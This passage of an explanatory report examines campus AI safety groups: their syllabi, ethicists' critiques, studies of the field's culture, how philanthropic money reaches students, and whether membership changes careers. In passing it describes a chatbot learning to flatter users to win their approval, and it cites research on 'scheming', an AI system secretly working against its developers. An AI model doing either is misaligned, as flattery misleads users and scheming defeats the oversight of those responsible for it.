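- Week 5 was on adversarial techniques for the same problem. In one version, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person judges the debate. The hope is that spotting a flaw is easier once an opponent has pointed it out.
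- Week 6 was on interpretability, which means studying the inside of a neural network to find out how it produces its answers.
- Week 7 was on governance. Participants could instead choose agent foundations, a more mathematical attempt to work out what it means for a system to have goals and act on them.

The readings for each of these weeks took 80 to 110 minutes. A separate governance course had eight weeks of reading and discussion and a four-week project. *AI Governance Course* presented it as a quick introduction to a subject where newcomers struggled to find context or career information.

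Current courses keep much of this but have changed the order and the emphasis. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the group's spring syllabus, moves from machine learning to the pace of AI progress, including forecasts of how long a task AI systems will be able to complete. It then divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means giving a system the right objective. If a company rewards a chatbot when users like its answers, the chatbot may learn to flatter them. Inner alignment means getting the system to adopt the objective it was given. A robot trained to fetch a cup in a kitchen where the cup is the only red object may instead learn to fetch red things, and nobody will notice until there is another red object in the kitchen.

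The biggest change is probably the greater role of evidence. The 2021 course began with motivations and arguments, and MIT's course now also offers "empirical evidence for misalignment". It covers the policy landscape and careers too. Harvard teaches governance separately from its technical course, so students who take only the technical course may hear very little about law.

Harvard's policy course for spring 2026 covered the speed of AI progress, misuse and misalignment, legal liability, and whether American limits on chip exports have worked. Students could finish the course either supporting or opposing a pause in AI development. One week covered competing "theories of victory", meaning accounts of how AI development could end well, which ranged from a pause to international cooperation to American dominance.

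BlueDot Impact's current introductory course, *AGI Strategy*, assumes more agreement at the start. It is a free 25-hour course for people who "don't think the people building AGI have a serious plan" and want to change that. BlueDot strongly recommends taking it before its *Technical AI Safety* course. Designing a course for people who already share a concern is reasonable, but Harvard's list of questions would better serve students who want to decide whether the concern is justified.

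### Have these courses ignored present harms?

Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's Ethical AI team, told the Washington Post in 2023 that "the conversation is just hijacked". She and other AI ethicists argue that the safety movement drowns out calls for remedies and diverts attention from harms that AI already causes, such as racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage and models that use artists' work without payment. She was criticising the movement as a whole rather than its reading lists, but many students first hear in a reading group which problems with AI are supposed to matter most.

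Current syllabuses support the first part of this. None of the questions that Harvard lists for its policy course is about discrimination, copyright, surveillance or workers' rights. The course's discussion of liability could cover some of these topics, and a good facilitator might raise the others, but the description doesn't suggest that students will spend much time on them. MIT's outline has the same emphasis.

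The claim that AI safety drowns out other concerns is harder to support from what campus groups do. A voluntary course of two hours a week doesn't stop a student from studying AI ethics. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which researches technology and society, has a student programme that covers AI policy and ethics. According to its *Student Leaders In AI*, the centre collaborated with AISST on a series of talks in spring 2025. Money and public attention are limited in a way that reading groups are not, so Gebru's complaint is stronger when applied to them.

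Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told the ethicists in reply that harms such as algorithmic racism deserved a robust response. He said these harms and the risks his organisation worked on shared a root problem, which was that AI systems did not behave as their programmers intended. He added that others had given the more theoretical risks too little attention because those risks seemed speculative, and compared them to pandemics before the coronavirus.

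The first part of Levine's reply works for only some of the ethicists' examples. A bank that wants a fair lending algorithm and gets a racist one has something like an alignment problem. But a company that copies artists' pictures to train a model gets what it intended, and the artists object to that intention. The same is true of much surveillance. Better alignment would make these systems follow their owners' wishes more reliably, which would not help the artists or the people being watched.

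His point about neglect was stronger. A funder can reasonably support work that others overlook, and the pandemic showed that a speculative risk can become real within a year. It can't show which other speculative risks will become real, though, and the argument from neglect weakens as a subject attracts more students and money. Someone choosing a syllabus now would need to argue that catastrophic risks are still more neglected than present harms, or that they are so much worse that relative neglect doesn't matter.

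### Who checks the readings

Paul Edwards, who taught Stanford's course on human extinction, found that the field's online forums worked like a form of peer review, with authors revising their posts in response to comments, and he liked how readable the posts were. But he objected that they bypassed the more exacting review by outside experts, and he thought people on the forums accepted dorm-room musings at face value. Asked whether AI could take over enough computers to end humanity, he answered "Not happening", because there would be too many humans in the loop for 20 or 30 years.

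ChatGPT and the models that followed persuaded him that there should be room to think about AI safety, though he still considered climate change the bigger threat. He seemed pleased that a postdoctoral researcher would soon teach alignment as "a regular Stanford class" in the computer science department.

Since then, people much closer to the field have made Edwards's complaint in more detail. *The perils of AI safety's insularity* appeared in Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, so it is hard to dismiss as an outside attack. It reports the reasons researchers gave David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, for not publishing in academic venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy.

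Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, gave a better reason. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Some academics have reportedly handed their reviewing to ChatGPT, and machine learning researchers of all kinds now post papers before review, so bypassing peer review is no longer peculiar to AI safety. But some of AI safety's alternatives seem unusually closed. Researchers must earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of the forum LessWrong, and working professionally on alignment is not enough.

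This matters more for students now that the courses rely on experiments. A group of researchers quoted in Transformer compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, to ape-language research from about 50 years ago. The ape researchers badly wanted apes to talk, and read too much into what the apes did. The critics take the risk of scheming seriously and want better evidence for it. A week on evidence for misalignment would be a good time to read their paper alongside the results they criticise.

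The groups are less cut off from universities than Edwards's remarks suggest. AISST's speakers have included the Harvard law professors Lawrence Lessig and Jonathan Zittrain and the computer scientist Boaz Barak, and students on its technical course often read research papers. But professors who speak at a group's dinner don't usually review its syllabus, and neither group says that academics outside the field do so.

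### A study of how the field forms its beliefs

The most detailed academic account of this culture is *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. The research began in 2022, when Ahmed was at Princeton. She said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that they started with the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded causes like AI safety before his company collapsed. They wanted to find out who worked on AI safety and how a small community sustained and spread its ideas.

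They studied four kinds of activity: career advice and online forums, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A later paper, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), describes the method as ethnography, the close observation of how a community behaves.

Their main finding is that several overlapping communities, including effective altruists and people who study existential risk, have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A prize competition, for instance, can produce both an argument and a new researcher. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they continue to influence how others think about AI. Ahmed said on the podcast that many members came from computer science, mathematics or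 physics, and had read the same few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

Ahmed and her colleagues open their paper with a hypothetical undergraduate who joins a student organisation, reads *Superintelligence*, chooses a career in AI safety and ends up building language models at a tech company. The route is recognisable from Harvard's and MIT's programmes, but none of the four activities the researchers analyse is a campus group. Their study is therefore good evidence of how ideas circulate around students, but much weaker evidence of what students come to believe after eight weeks of dinner meetings. UC Santa Cruz (2025) later announced a talk in which Ahmed would present early findings from interviews, which should be a better source on individual members.

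When members of a close-knit community learn a belief from their friends and funders, that is a reason to check it, but the belief may still be right. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* notes that the community relies on trust and reputation, which could lead everyone to make the same mistake, and proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can challenge their claims. A campus group could do this on a small scale by putting its full reading list online and inviting a sceptical professor to criticise it.

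Ahmed has also criticised the community for hiding its connections. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, she said that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention links to effective altruism. This is consistent with Mukobi's email, and MIT AI Alignment's description of its programmes doesn't mention the movement either. The omission may be innocent, since organisers set up separate AI safety groups partly for students who had no interest in effective altruism. Even so, MIT AI Alignment could easily add a sentence about its origins.

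More recently, Ahmed said in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that the view of AGI as the key to solving all social problems receives far more funding than work on the everyday harms of AI. Her criticism covers more than AI safety, because it includes companies that want to build AGI as quickly as possible.

### Stanford's Critical AI Group

Stanford students can now join the Stanford Critical AI Group, which starts from premises much closer to Gebru's. In its 2026 founding statement, *Stanford, are you awake?*, the group argues that governments should treat AI as a normal technology, like electricity or aviation, that spreads gradually and that people can control through rules for each sector. It rejects the picture of AI as a "rogue superintelligent entity" beyond the reach of existing institutions.

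The group believes too much attention goes to superintelligence and other speculative risks, and blames funding from AI companies and effective altruist groups. It would rather study surveillance, military uses, the environmental cost of data centres, chatbots that harm vulnerable users by flattering them, and the largely unseen labour behind AI systems. Its claim that these harms are "strategically buried" seems overstated, at least on campuses, where several have prompted petitions and marches.

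Its activities also differ from those of a safety group. The statement describes workshops, a shared "AI Solidarity Lexicon" and working groups on subjects such as surveillance pricing and the history of tech manifestos, rather than an eight-week course with an application form. Members range from undergraduates to faculty, and the signatories include Terry Winograd, a Stanford professor emeritus of computer science. Critical AI had professors among its signatories from the beginning, whereas Mukobi had planned to avoid courting sceptical professors until his group was better established. The professors' involvement also makes Critical AI less clearly a student organisation.

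The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Critical AI wants mandatory regulation and says tests of AI systems are useful when they address the right social problems. It also says it is not calling for a ban or a moratorium, while Harvard's safety group includes a pause among the options its students debate. The two sides disagree mainly about whether ordinary institutions can keep control of much more capable systems. If institutions can do so, the safety groups are focusing on the wrong problems. Otherwise, rules like those for electricity and aviation will not be enough, and Critical AI's working groups will have prepared for a technology that is slower and easier to manage.

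## Who pays, and how the money reaches a campus

Stanford's Critical AI Group objects to AI safety's funding as well as its ideas. Most of the money for campus AI safety groups comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. They started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of donors in the field. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, grew out of a partnership between that foundation and GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Coefficient Giving's staff choose the grants, but a legally separate body often pays out the money, so its records usually list grants as "recommended".

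Until July 2025, Open Philanthropy dealt directly with most student organisers. The money now goes through Kairos, and usually a second nonprofit, before it reaches a campus.

### Open Philanthropy's direct grants

In 2022 Open Philanthropy launched the University Organizer Fellowship, which paid organisers for their time and covered their groups' expenses. It replaced a programme at the Centre for Effective Altruism and accepted a much wider range of groups, including AI safety clubs. Claire Zabel, who announced the fellowship with her Open Philanthropy colleague Bergal, argued that most people already think human extinction would be terrible, so students could join an AI safety group without first accepting effective altruism. She also expected paid organisers to look less odd in an AI safety group, because people associate AI with well-paid technology jobs.

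The EA Infrastructure Fund, a smaller donor, then stopped most of its funding for university groups. In *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding*, it told organisers of EA university groups to apply to Open Philanthropy or the Centre for Effective Altruism instead. Many AI safety groups began inside those EA groups, so they too had one fewer place to apply for funding.

When Open Philanthropy announced the fellowship, it had assessed 78 organisers directly and offered money to 47. Asya Bergal's main criteria were open-mindedness, a good understanding of the group's subject, enough social skill not to put people off, and real care for the group. She thought a weak grasp of the subject was riskier in an energetic organiser, who could misrepresent important ideas to more people. She was more lenient in places far from any existing community, where a better organiser was unlikely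 to appear within a few years.

Open Philanthropy reported that the fellowship had cost about $5.9 million by April 2024. Its page *University Organizer Fellowship* (2025) gives a final total of $6,798,374 for 2022 to 2024 and lists more than 120 places, from Harvard to Lupane State University in Zimbabwe. The average is a little over $50,000 per place.

This total overstates what AI safety groups received, because the fellowship also funded EA and other groups. The list includes EA groups in Munich and Albuquerque, but gives no amount for any of them. Open Philanthropy (2024) said that the vast majority of the money that didn't go to EA groups went to AI safety groups, but did not say how large the EA share was.

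Recipients had to do little paperwork. The AI Safety Initiative Groningen got its grant after a written application and an online interview. Its only obligation was to send a report of at least two paragraphs on how it had used the money, within 30 days of the grant's end.

### What an undergraduate could earn

In July 2023 the Washington Post reported that Open Philanthropy's new fellowship paid undergraduate leaders "as much as $80,000 a year". The figure matches the top of the full-time pay range in Open Philanthropy's own terms, but part-time organisers received a proportion of that range.

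| | Washington Post | Open Philanthropy's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate pay, per year | Up to $80,000 | $45,000 to $80,000 for full-time work in the US, less for part-time |
| Health insurance, per year | $14,500 | $14,050, for full-time organisers in the US only |
| Group expenses, per year | Up to $100,000 | Commonly $2,000 to $40,000 |

The Post seems to have swapped two digits in the insurance figure. Its $100,000 figure for expenses probably came from another programme, Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship*, which automatically offered that amount to fellows who supported student groups. The fellowship was a selective two-year award for people early in their careers, and an ordinary campus organiser would not have received it.

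Hardly any undergraduates could have worked full-time as organisers while taking a degree. According to Open Philanthropy, most of its grants went to people working 15 hours a week or less. Someone who worked 15 hours of a 40-hour week for a year would have earned between about $17,000 and $30,000 on the terms the Post quoted. The Post's figure was a real maximum, but it gave a misleading idea of what student leaders typically earned.

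The article was still right that the pay was unusual. Most student societies depend on volunteers, and even $17,000 is a lot to pay someone to run a club.

Open Philanthropy later switched to hourly rates of $21 to $27 for part-time undergraduates in the US and £15 to £19 in Britain. An American student working 15 hours a week for a 30-week academic year would have earned between $9,450 and $12,150. The terms also allowed organisers to spend up to a tenth of their paid time learning about their group's subject, for example by reading machine learning papers.

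Zabel had justified generous pay by arguing that raising an organiser's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worthwhile if it made a group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than median. For someone working 15 hours a week over 30 weeks, the rise costs $6,750 a year. At a 5% chance of success, that is $135,000 for each additional strong group, so Zabel must have thought a strong group was worth at least that much more than a median one. The argument's weak point is that the 5% was an assumption. She admitted that she wasn't sure the fellowship would achieve it, and called the fellowship an experiment worth trying for a few years.

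She also worried that money would attract people who didn't share the funder's goals. It is hard to measure how well an organiser has done, so a funder has to rely on the organiser caring about the result. But she had also heard many accounts of promising people who lost interest when the pay was low.

### Why undergraduate stipends ended

Open Philanthropy stopped accepting new stipend applications from undergraduates after 31 December 2024. Students who had already applied could still receive money, generally until the end of that academic year. On 21 January 2025 Open Philanthropy corrected its announcement to add an exception for graduate students, explaining that paying them was less unusual and that their time was worth more on average. It also continued to fund non-students who organised full-time for AI safety groups.

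The evidence for ending the stipends was mixed. Organisers whom Open Philanthropy surveyed said the stipends made them more motivated and effective, and that they worked longer hours. Some could not have organised without the money. The same surveys found that other students often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, and that some organisers were reluctant to mention them. Open Philanthropy concluded that students who were already defending unusual ideas about AI shouldn't also have to defend being paid. It called ending the stipends a difficult decision.

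Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected in the comments that a funder wastes money if it gives up a cost-effective grant to look frugal. He added that EA organisers would now find it harder to explain themselves, because their clubs teach people to choose what works even when it looks strange. Another commenter replied that an organiser's main job is to attract people, so an organiser is less effective if being paid puts people off. This seems right, although the commenter didn't show how many students the stipends put off. Open Philanthropy also didn't publish separate survey results for AI safety groups, where Zabel had expected payment to look more normal.

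Another commenter was concerned about fairness, because running a group helps a student get a job in the field and students from wealthy families can more easily afford to do it unpaid. The commenter suggested keeping stipends for students with financial need and capping them at normal campus wages. This would have kept some organisers who could not work unpaid, while removing the high rates that were hardest to defend. Open Philanthropy did not adopt the suggestion, and its 2025 terms offered stipends only to graduate students, at $25 to $32 an hour in the US.

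Kairos kept the restriction when it took over. Its July 2025 announcement offered stipends to "select graduate student organizers". *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026) describes the call for autumn 2026, which still mentioned stipends only for graduate students. An undergraduate president can now get money for group expenses such as dinners, but not for time spent organising.

### The grants for Harvard and MIT

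A few groups received much more than the ordinary fellowship offered. The Post reported that Luby and Edwards got more than $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, whose work included sponsoring a student group. Groups at Harvard and MIT received their money through the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI).

The largest grant for the two groups was $1.17 million in October 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024). It covered both groups' operating costs. A smaller grant in May 2025 paid for a three-day conference on artificial general intelligence that members of the Harvard group ran with the university's Berkman Klein Center, according to Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*.

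| Purpose | Amount | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBAI's outreach and education, including the Harvard and MIT groups | $387,741 | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
| Office rent for the MIT group | $143,751 | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
| Education and outreach for Harvard students | $550,000 | After March 2023 | Good Ventures |
| Operating costs and office for the MIT group | $612,470 | December 2023 | Good Ventures |
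| Operating costs of both groups | $1,170,000 | October 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Conference run by Harvard members | $140,000 | May 2025 | Longterm Wiki |

These grants total just over $3 million, although the first also paid for other work. The total excludes $78,000 for a workshop for organisers and two grants worth $284,629 for bootcamps in Berkeley and Massachusetts and a student research programme at Harvard and MIT. Harvard and MIT are also on the fellowship's list of places, so some of their organisers probably received stipends as well.

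Ordinary groups commonly request $2,000 to $10,000 a year for expenses, according to Open Philanthropy's 2025 terms. The $1.17 million grant can't be compared with that annual range because neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy states in its record of the grant how long the money lasted.

The earlier grants suggest that the new one covered about a year. Harvard's $550,000 and MIT's $612,470 total $1,162,470, almost exactly the amount of the new grant, which arrived ten months after MIT's. Assuming the groups shared the new grant equally, each received $585,000 if it covered one year, or 58 to 292 times the usual request. If it covered two years, each received $292,500 a year, or 29 to 146 times the usual request.

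Even on the two-year assumption, Harvard and MIT would have shared $585,000 a year. At $10,000 each, the roughly 70 AI safety groups that existed worldwide in 2024 would have requested a total of $700,000 a year, only about a fifth more.

But the two sums cover different expenses. An ordinary group requests money for food, supplies, publicity and rooms, whereas the Harvard and MIT groups have offices that members use all week. One grant of $143,751 was solely for rent on the MIT group's office. The Harvard group also has many more members than a new group is likely to have. Some larger groups elsewhere also requested more than $10,000, and the common range given in earlier terms went as high as $40,000.

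Even so, the comparison suggests that the Harvard and MIT groups are not typical of campus groups. A typical organiser can't offer members an office or computing resources, and has to decide whether the budget covers a weekly dinner.

### The handover to Kairos

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for passing most AI safety groups to Kairos in July 2025. It wanted to hand over its small grant programmes where possible, because each takes a lot of attention for the amount of money involved. It also thought that organisers benefited from active support, which Kairos was better placed to provide. The second reason appears sincere, because Bergal and Zabel had already warned in 2022 that their team had limited capacity and might not support organisers as well as it wanted to.

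Open Philanthropy said it had not changed its mind about the value of student groups, and the later funding for Kairos makes that claim credible.

Kairos already ran the Fieldbuilder Support Program, a mentoring scheme that had recently separated from the Centre for Effective Altruism. When Kairos launched, the scheme paired each organiser with a mentor for an initial three weeks, and most continued for the whole semester. Pathfinder combined this scheme with Open Philanthropy's money.

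Open Philanthropy was already funding Kairos before the handover. It recommended $886,285 for advising, workshops and mentoring for AI safety groups, a grant that Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project* dates to October 2024. Another $195,000 for general support followed in June 2025. The handover therefore changed who assessed students' applications, but the money still came from the same donors.

Kairos promised to fund groups at levels similar to before and to hold applicants to a similar standard. Each new group would first get $500, then longer-term funding based on a budget that its organisers drafted with their mentor. Organisers who didn't need a mentor could apply for only the funding, through Pathfinder Support Grants.

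Applicants for these grants submit a one-semester budget through Kairos' form, *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*. They can request money for expenses including reading groups, speakers, food, conference travel, computing and publicity. For spring 2026, those who applied by 23 November would hear back by 2 February, after term has started at many universities. Applicants are also asked how many graduate students will spend at least 15 hours a week on organising, not counting research.

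### Fiscal sponsorship, from donor to pizza

A university club is not normally a legal entity, so Open Philanthropy's money for a group often went to an organiser's personal bank account. An undergraduate could then be holding several thousand dollars meant for group expenses such as food, and have to explain the money to the tax authorities.

Kairos now uses the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit, as a fiscal sponsor to hold the money instead. For most groups, the money now reaches the pizzeria like this:

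1. Coefficient Giving makes a grant to Kairos, mainly with money from Moskovitz and Tuna.
2. Kairos accepts a group and approves its budget.
3. BERI takes the group on as its fiscal sponsor, and the group receives a payment card with a spending limit, which Kairos funds.
4. The organiser buys the pizza with the card.

A group with its own legal entity can receive a grant instead of using the card. Paying graduate students is more complicated, because a stipend is personal income. In July 2025, Kairos had not decided how to pay them and suggested that BERI might hire them as contractors or employees.

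The new arrangement simplifies students' taxes and saves them from having to keep club money separate from their own. It also shows the nonprofits in much more detail what groups buy. Groningen had to account for its Open Philanthropy grant in a two-paragraph report, whereas a card records each payment. Kairos listed easier tracking among the benefits. This doesn't necessarily give funders control over what a group does.

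The amounts are small enough that the price of dinner matters. If food costs $8 a head, feeding a reading group of 32 people, the size of UBC's first, costs $256 a week. Kairos's initial $500 would run out during the second week. Dinners for one eight-week course would cost about $2,050, which would use up the smallest common annual request.

### Kairos's $50 million

In September 2026 Kairos announced that Coefficient Giving had given it $50 million for two years. This is about 46 times the two earlier grants for Kairos combined. Kairos called the grant one of Coefficient Giving's largest commitments so far to AI safety field-building.

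The money covers every programme that Kairos runs, not just its work with campus groups. These programmes include SPAR, a part-time research programme for which Kairos expected well over 500 participants in the latest round. Kairos also runs the Generator Residency, for people who want to do AI safety work other than research, and the Global Challenges Project, a series of short workshops. It plans to start an incubator for new organisations and a shared database of promising candidates, and has promised a "large initial budget" for its special projects team.

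Kairos did not publish how much each programme would get, but a rough calculation suggests that campus groups' own expenses will take only a small part of the $25 million available annually. If Pathfinder supports 80 universities and gives each $10,000 a year, it will spend $800,000, or about 3% of the total. At $40,000 each, the upper end of Open Philanthropy's earlier range, it would spend $3.2 million, or 13%.

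Those figures leave out the cost of supporting the groups. Kairos is building a team to do this, and wants to pay regional organisers, start groups at top universities and set up residencies where organisers can learn from other groups. Its advertised salaries start at $105,000 for generalist roles and reach $270,000 for senior staff in the San Francisco Bay Area, so one senior employee could cost more than 25 ordinary groups spend on food, rooms and posters.

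An unusual reason Kairos gave for spending more on students is that it now expects the most promising to make a difference sooner. When it started, it worried that AI might develop too quickly for people early in their careers to make a difference, and estimated that even the most promising would need one to three years. It now estimates five to nine months, partly because more people are leaving university or well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. The estimate applies only to those it considers most promising, such as the top 30% of Pathfinder participants, so it supports spending on workshops and job placement more than on food for everyone at a reading group.

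### Other sources of money

Before Open Philanthropy became so dominant, groups might have hoped for money from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. The fund ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022, just as campus groups were multiplying, and EA lost one of its largest donors. The Post named Bankman-Fried among the donors who had helped bring worries about AI into the mainstream, but gave no figure for his support of student groups. Recipients also risked losing money they already had, because the managers of a bankrupt company can try to recover gifts it made before it failed.

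The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is the best-known alternative with a different donor. It gave about $35 million in 89 AI safety grants in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Tallinn's priorities include limits on AI development, liability laws and ways to switch systems off. A campus group that works on those subjects might interest the fund, but the *Bulletin* does not record how much of the $35 million went to students.

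Some smaller funds seem better suited to a student with a modest project. The Long-Term Future Fund grants $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, although it has warned of delays. Manifund, a website where every grant is public, can pay within days. BlueDot Impact began making small grants in 2026. These funds are less independent of the main donor than they appear. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, and Moskovitz is among the first donors to Lightcone Commons, a fund that Habryka announced in 2026.

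Many universities and student unions give registered clubs free rooms and a small budget, which a group can combine with outside money. The founders of UBC's group gave up the chance of this support by not registering. For a small reading group, a free classroom may be worth more than another $500. But university support won't cover an office or a bootcamp, so more ambitious groups still need philanthropic funding.

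AI companies are another possible source. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, but the *Bulletin* estimates that it will give $250 million in 2026. The foundation's priorities include the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, but the *Bulletin* mentions no programme for campus groups. If some of this money reached campus groups, they would have a second large donor, but also a financial link to a company whose products they worry about.

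### How concentrated the funding is

In 2025, the donors in the *Bulletin*'s table gave roughly $550 million to AI safety. About $400 million of that, or nearly three quarters, came from Coefficient Giving. These figures are estimates, and some money appears twice because one fund gives to another. For 2026, the *Bulletin* expects Coefficient Giving to provide $1 billion of about $1.8 billion, which would lower its share to 56%.

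Campus groups probably depend on Open Philanthropy more heavily than the field as a whole does. Its grants through CBAI that went at least partly to the Harvard and MIT groups came to about $2.9 million by October 2024. If half of the University Organizer Fellowship's $6.8 million also went to AI safety groups, the total would be about $6.3 million, and other donors would have had to give about $1.6 million to bring Open Philanthropy's share below 80%. If only a quarter did, they would still have had to give more than $1.1 million.

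Open Philanthropy probably provided over 80% of the groups' funding. Student unions could not have given nearly as much. If all 70 groups had received $1,000 a year from their universities for three years, the total would have been only $210,000. The estimate isn't certain, because another philanthropist could have given $1 million or more, perhaps in a few large grants.

This describes total dollars, not the number of groups funded. A few well-funded universities account for much of the total, and some small groups may receive nothing from Coefficient Giving because they need only a room and a reading list.

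Tax records can make the funding look more varied than it is. Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*, which compiles American tax filings, lists three grantmakers that gave CBAI $3.5 million in 2023 and 2024. Two of them, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund and the Good Ventures Foundation, have clear ties to Moskovitz and Tuna. The largest is the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which gave $2.4 million for "Sciences". Its 2023 payment was $550,000, the same amount that Open Philanthropy recommended for outreach to Harvard students. The community foundation was therefore probably passing on money that Open Philanthropy had directed, and the money from all three grantmakers may have come from Moskovitz and Tuna.

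The published records have other gaps. Open Philanthropy listed the universities in its fellowship without saying what each received, and its descriptions of the Harvard and MIT grants don't separate rent from salaries or food. Coefficient Giving makes some AI safety grants that it doesn't publish, according to a *Bulletin* article whose author didn't know the total. Tax filings appear late and don't normally show gifts from individuals.

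Since the handover, funding has been harder to trace to a particular campus. Kairos publishes the number of organisers and universities in Pathfinder, but its announcements do not list what each group receives. Purchases that students make with the fiscal sponsor's card will probably appear in public accounts as part of a nonprofit's expenses, without naming the student group. A group can publish its funding details itself, as Groningen did with its Open Philanthropy grant.

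## Whether membership changes careers

Funders pay for reading groups and food because they expect some of the students to spend their careers on AI safety. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal, whose team at Coefficient Giving funds this work, argues that persuading an equally talented friend to join the field for life takes a little time and almost doubles a person's own lifetime contribution. She adds that this depends on how easy such people are to persuade and on what the persuader would otherwise have done. Her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and she believes that even simple programmes can reliably change what people work on.

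### The 2023 survey

Her main evidence is a survey that her team ran in 2023. The 329 respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff at AI safety nonprofits and promising people early in their careers. One open-ended question asked them to list the four influences that mattered most to their current career path, and some people wrote things like "my partner". University groups came first, with 82 people (25%) listing one. Next were 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, with 66 people (20%), and EA conferences, with 38 (12%).

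Chin and Rodskog cite this result as a reason to start more AI safety groups, and call university groups "the single most common career influence". University groups did rank first, but three quarters of respondents didn't list one. The ranking may also depend on how Bergal's team sorted the answers by hand, using categories she calls somewhat subjective. The team counted all university groups as one influence but counted each writer separately. Six writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer, received 101 mentions in total. Some respondents probably named more than one of them, so it is unclear whether a single category for writers would have ranked above university groups.

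The survey is also weaker evidence about AI safety groups than Chin and Rodskog's use of it suggests. Separate AI safety clubs became common only in 2022. Most people who had finished a degree and found a job by 2023 would have been students too early to join one, so many of the 82 probably meant an EA club. Bergal's published table doesn't separate the two. She also tells the stories of nine people whose work she admires, who include members of both kinds of group. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research and Gabriel Wu of OpenAI came through Harvard's AI safety group. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving and Ryan Kidd, who directs the research programme MATS, came through EA groups at Oxford and the University of Queensland.

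Bergal's team ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants. Of the respondents, 60% listed at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* repeats this finding as evidence that field-building works, although 80,000 Hours is itself a grantee and came second in the survey. The numbers could still be right, and asking an open question is a good way to avoid steering people towards a funder's favourite projects. But some respondents probably worked for organisations that relied on the team's money, which gave them a reason to answer generously.

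The team's earlier survey, in 2020, is of little help for comparison, partly because hardly any AI safety groups existed then. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, describes the respondents as a subset of people doing, or interested in, work that longtermists consider a priority. Open Philanthropy also chose not to rank the influences publicly, kept some results private, and warned that the survey was better at detecting influences from some years than from others.

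Both surveys covered people who were already in the field or close to it, so a student who attended a reading group for a term and then chose an unrelated career would not have received a questionnaire. The results can show that many people in the field remember a university group as important, but not what proportion of a group's members enter the field.

### Who would have gone anyway

Suppose 20 of a group's 100 members later take jobs in AI safety, but 15 of them would have done so anyway. Although 20% of members entered the field, the group changed only five careers. This is its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group. All 20 people who took these jobs could still truthfully list the group among their four main influences.

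The other 15 may have gained something too. Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that he would probably have entered the field eventually, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. If a group brings 15 people into the field a year early, the field gains 15 years of work. This matters much more to someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years than to someone who expects it in 2060. The five could also add less to the field than it appears. If an employer had one vacancy and would otherwise have hired someone almost as good, the field gained only the difference between the two candidates.

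Groups attract students who are already interested in AI safety, so many members might have entered the field anyway. At Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, Khire and colleagues found that almost everyone who completed a competitive fellowship, or who seems likely to stay in the field, had expressed interest early on. They recommend that organisers concentrate their time on such people. This is sensible for a group with few organisers, but it makes the group's effect harder to measure, because the students who get the most help may be those who would have entered the field without it.

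Founders are an even clearer case of people whose interest predates the group. *Reflections on building an AI policy student group* describes a George Washington University student who read about AI risk for a year, completed BlueDot Impact's governance course and spent a summer running public workshops on AI safety before starting the university's AI policy group. If this founder ends up working in AI policy, BlueDot might deserve some of the credit, but the group didn't spark the founder's interest.

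Some members do seem to change direction because of a group. One commenter on Khire and colleagues' post said that Georgia Tech's group had played a substantial role in introducing them to existential risk, and that they now work on AI safety full-time. Kaufman had long thought that superintelligence would be frightening but assumed that nobody would build it in his lifetime. He joined Harvard's reading group, made most of his close friends there, and met his future employer, Buck Shlegeris, at one of its retreats. The group very likely made a difference to him, but language models were also improving quickly at the time, and according to Bergal's account, that is why he came to see the problem as urgent.

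### Kairos's 80 full-time jobs

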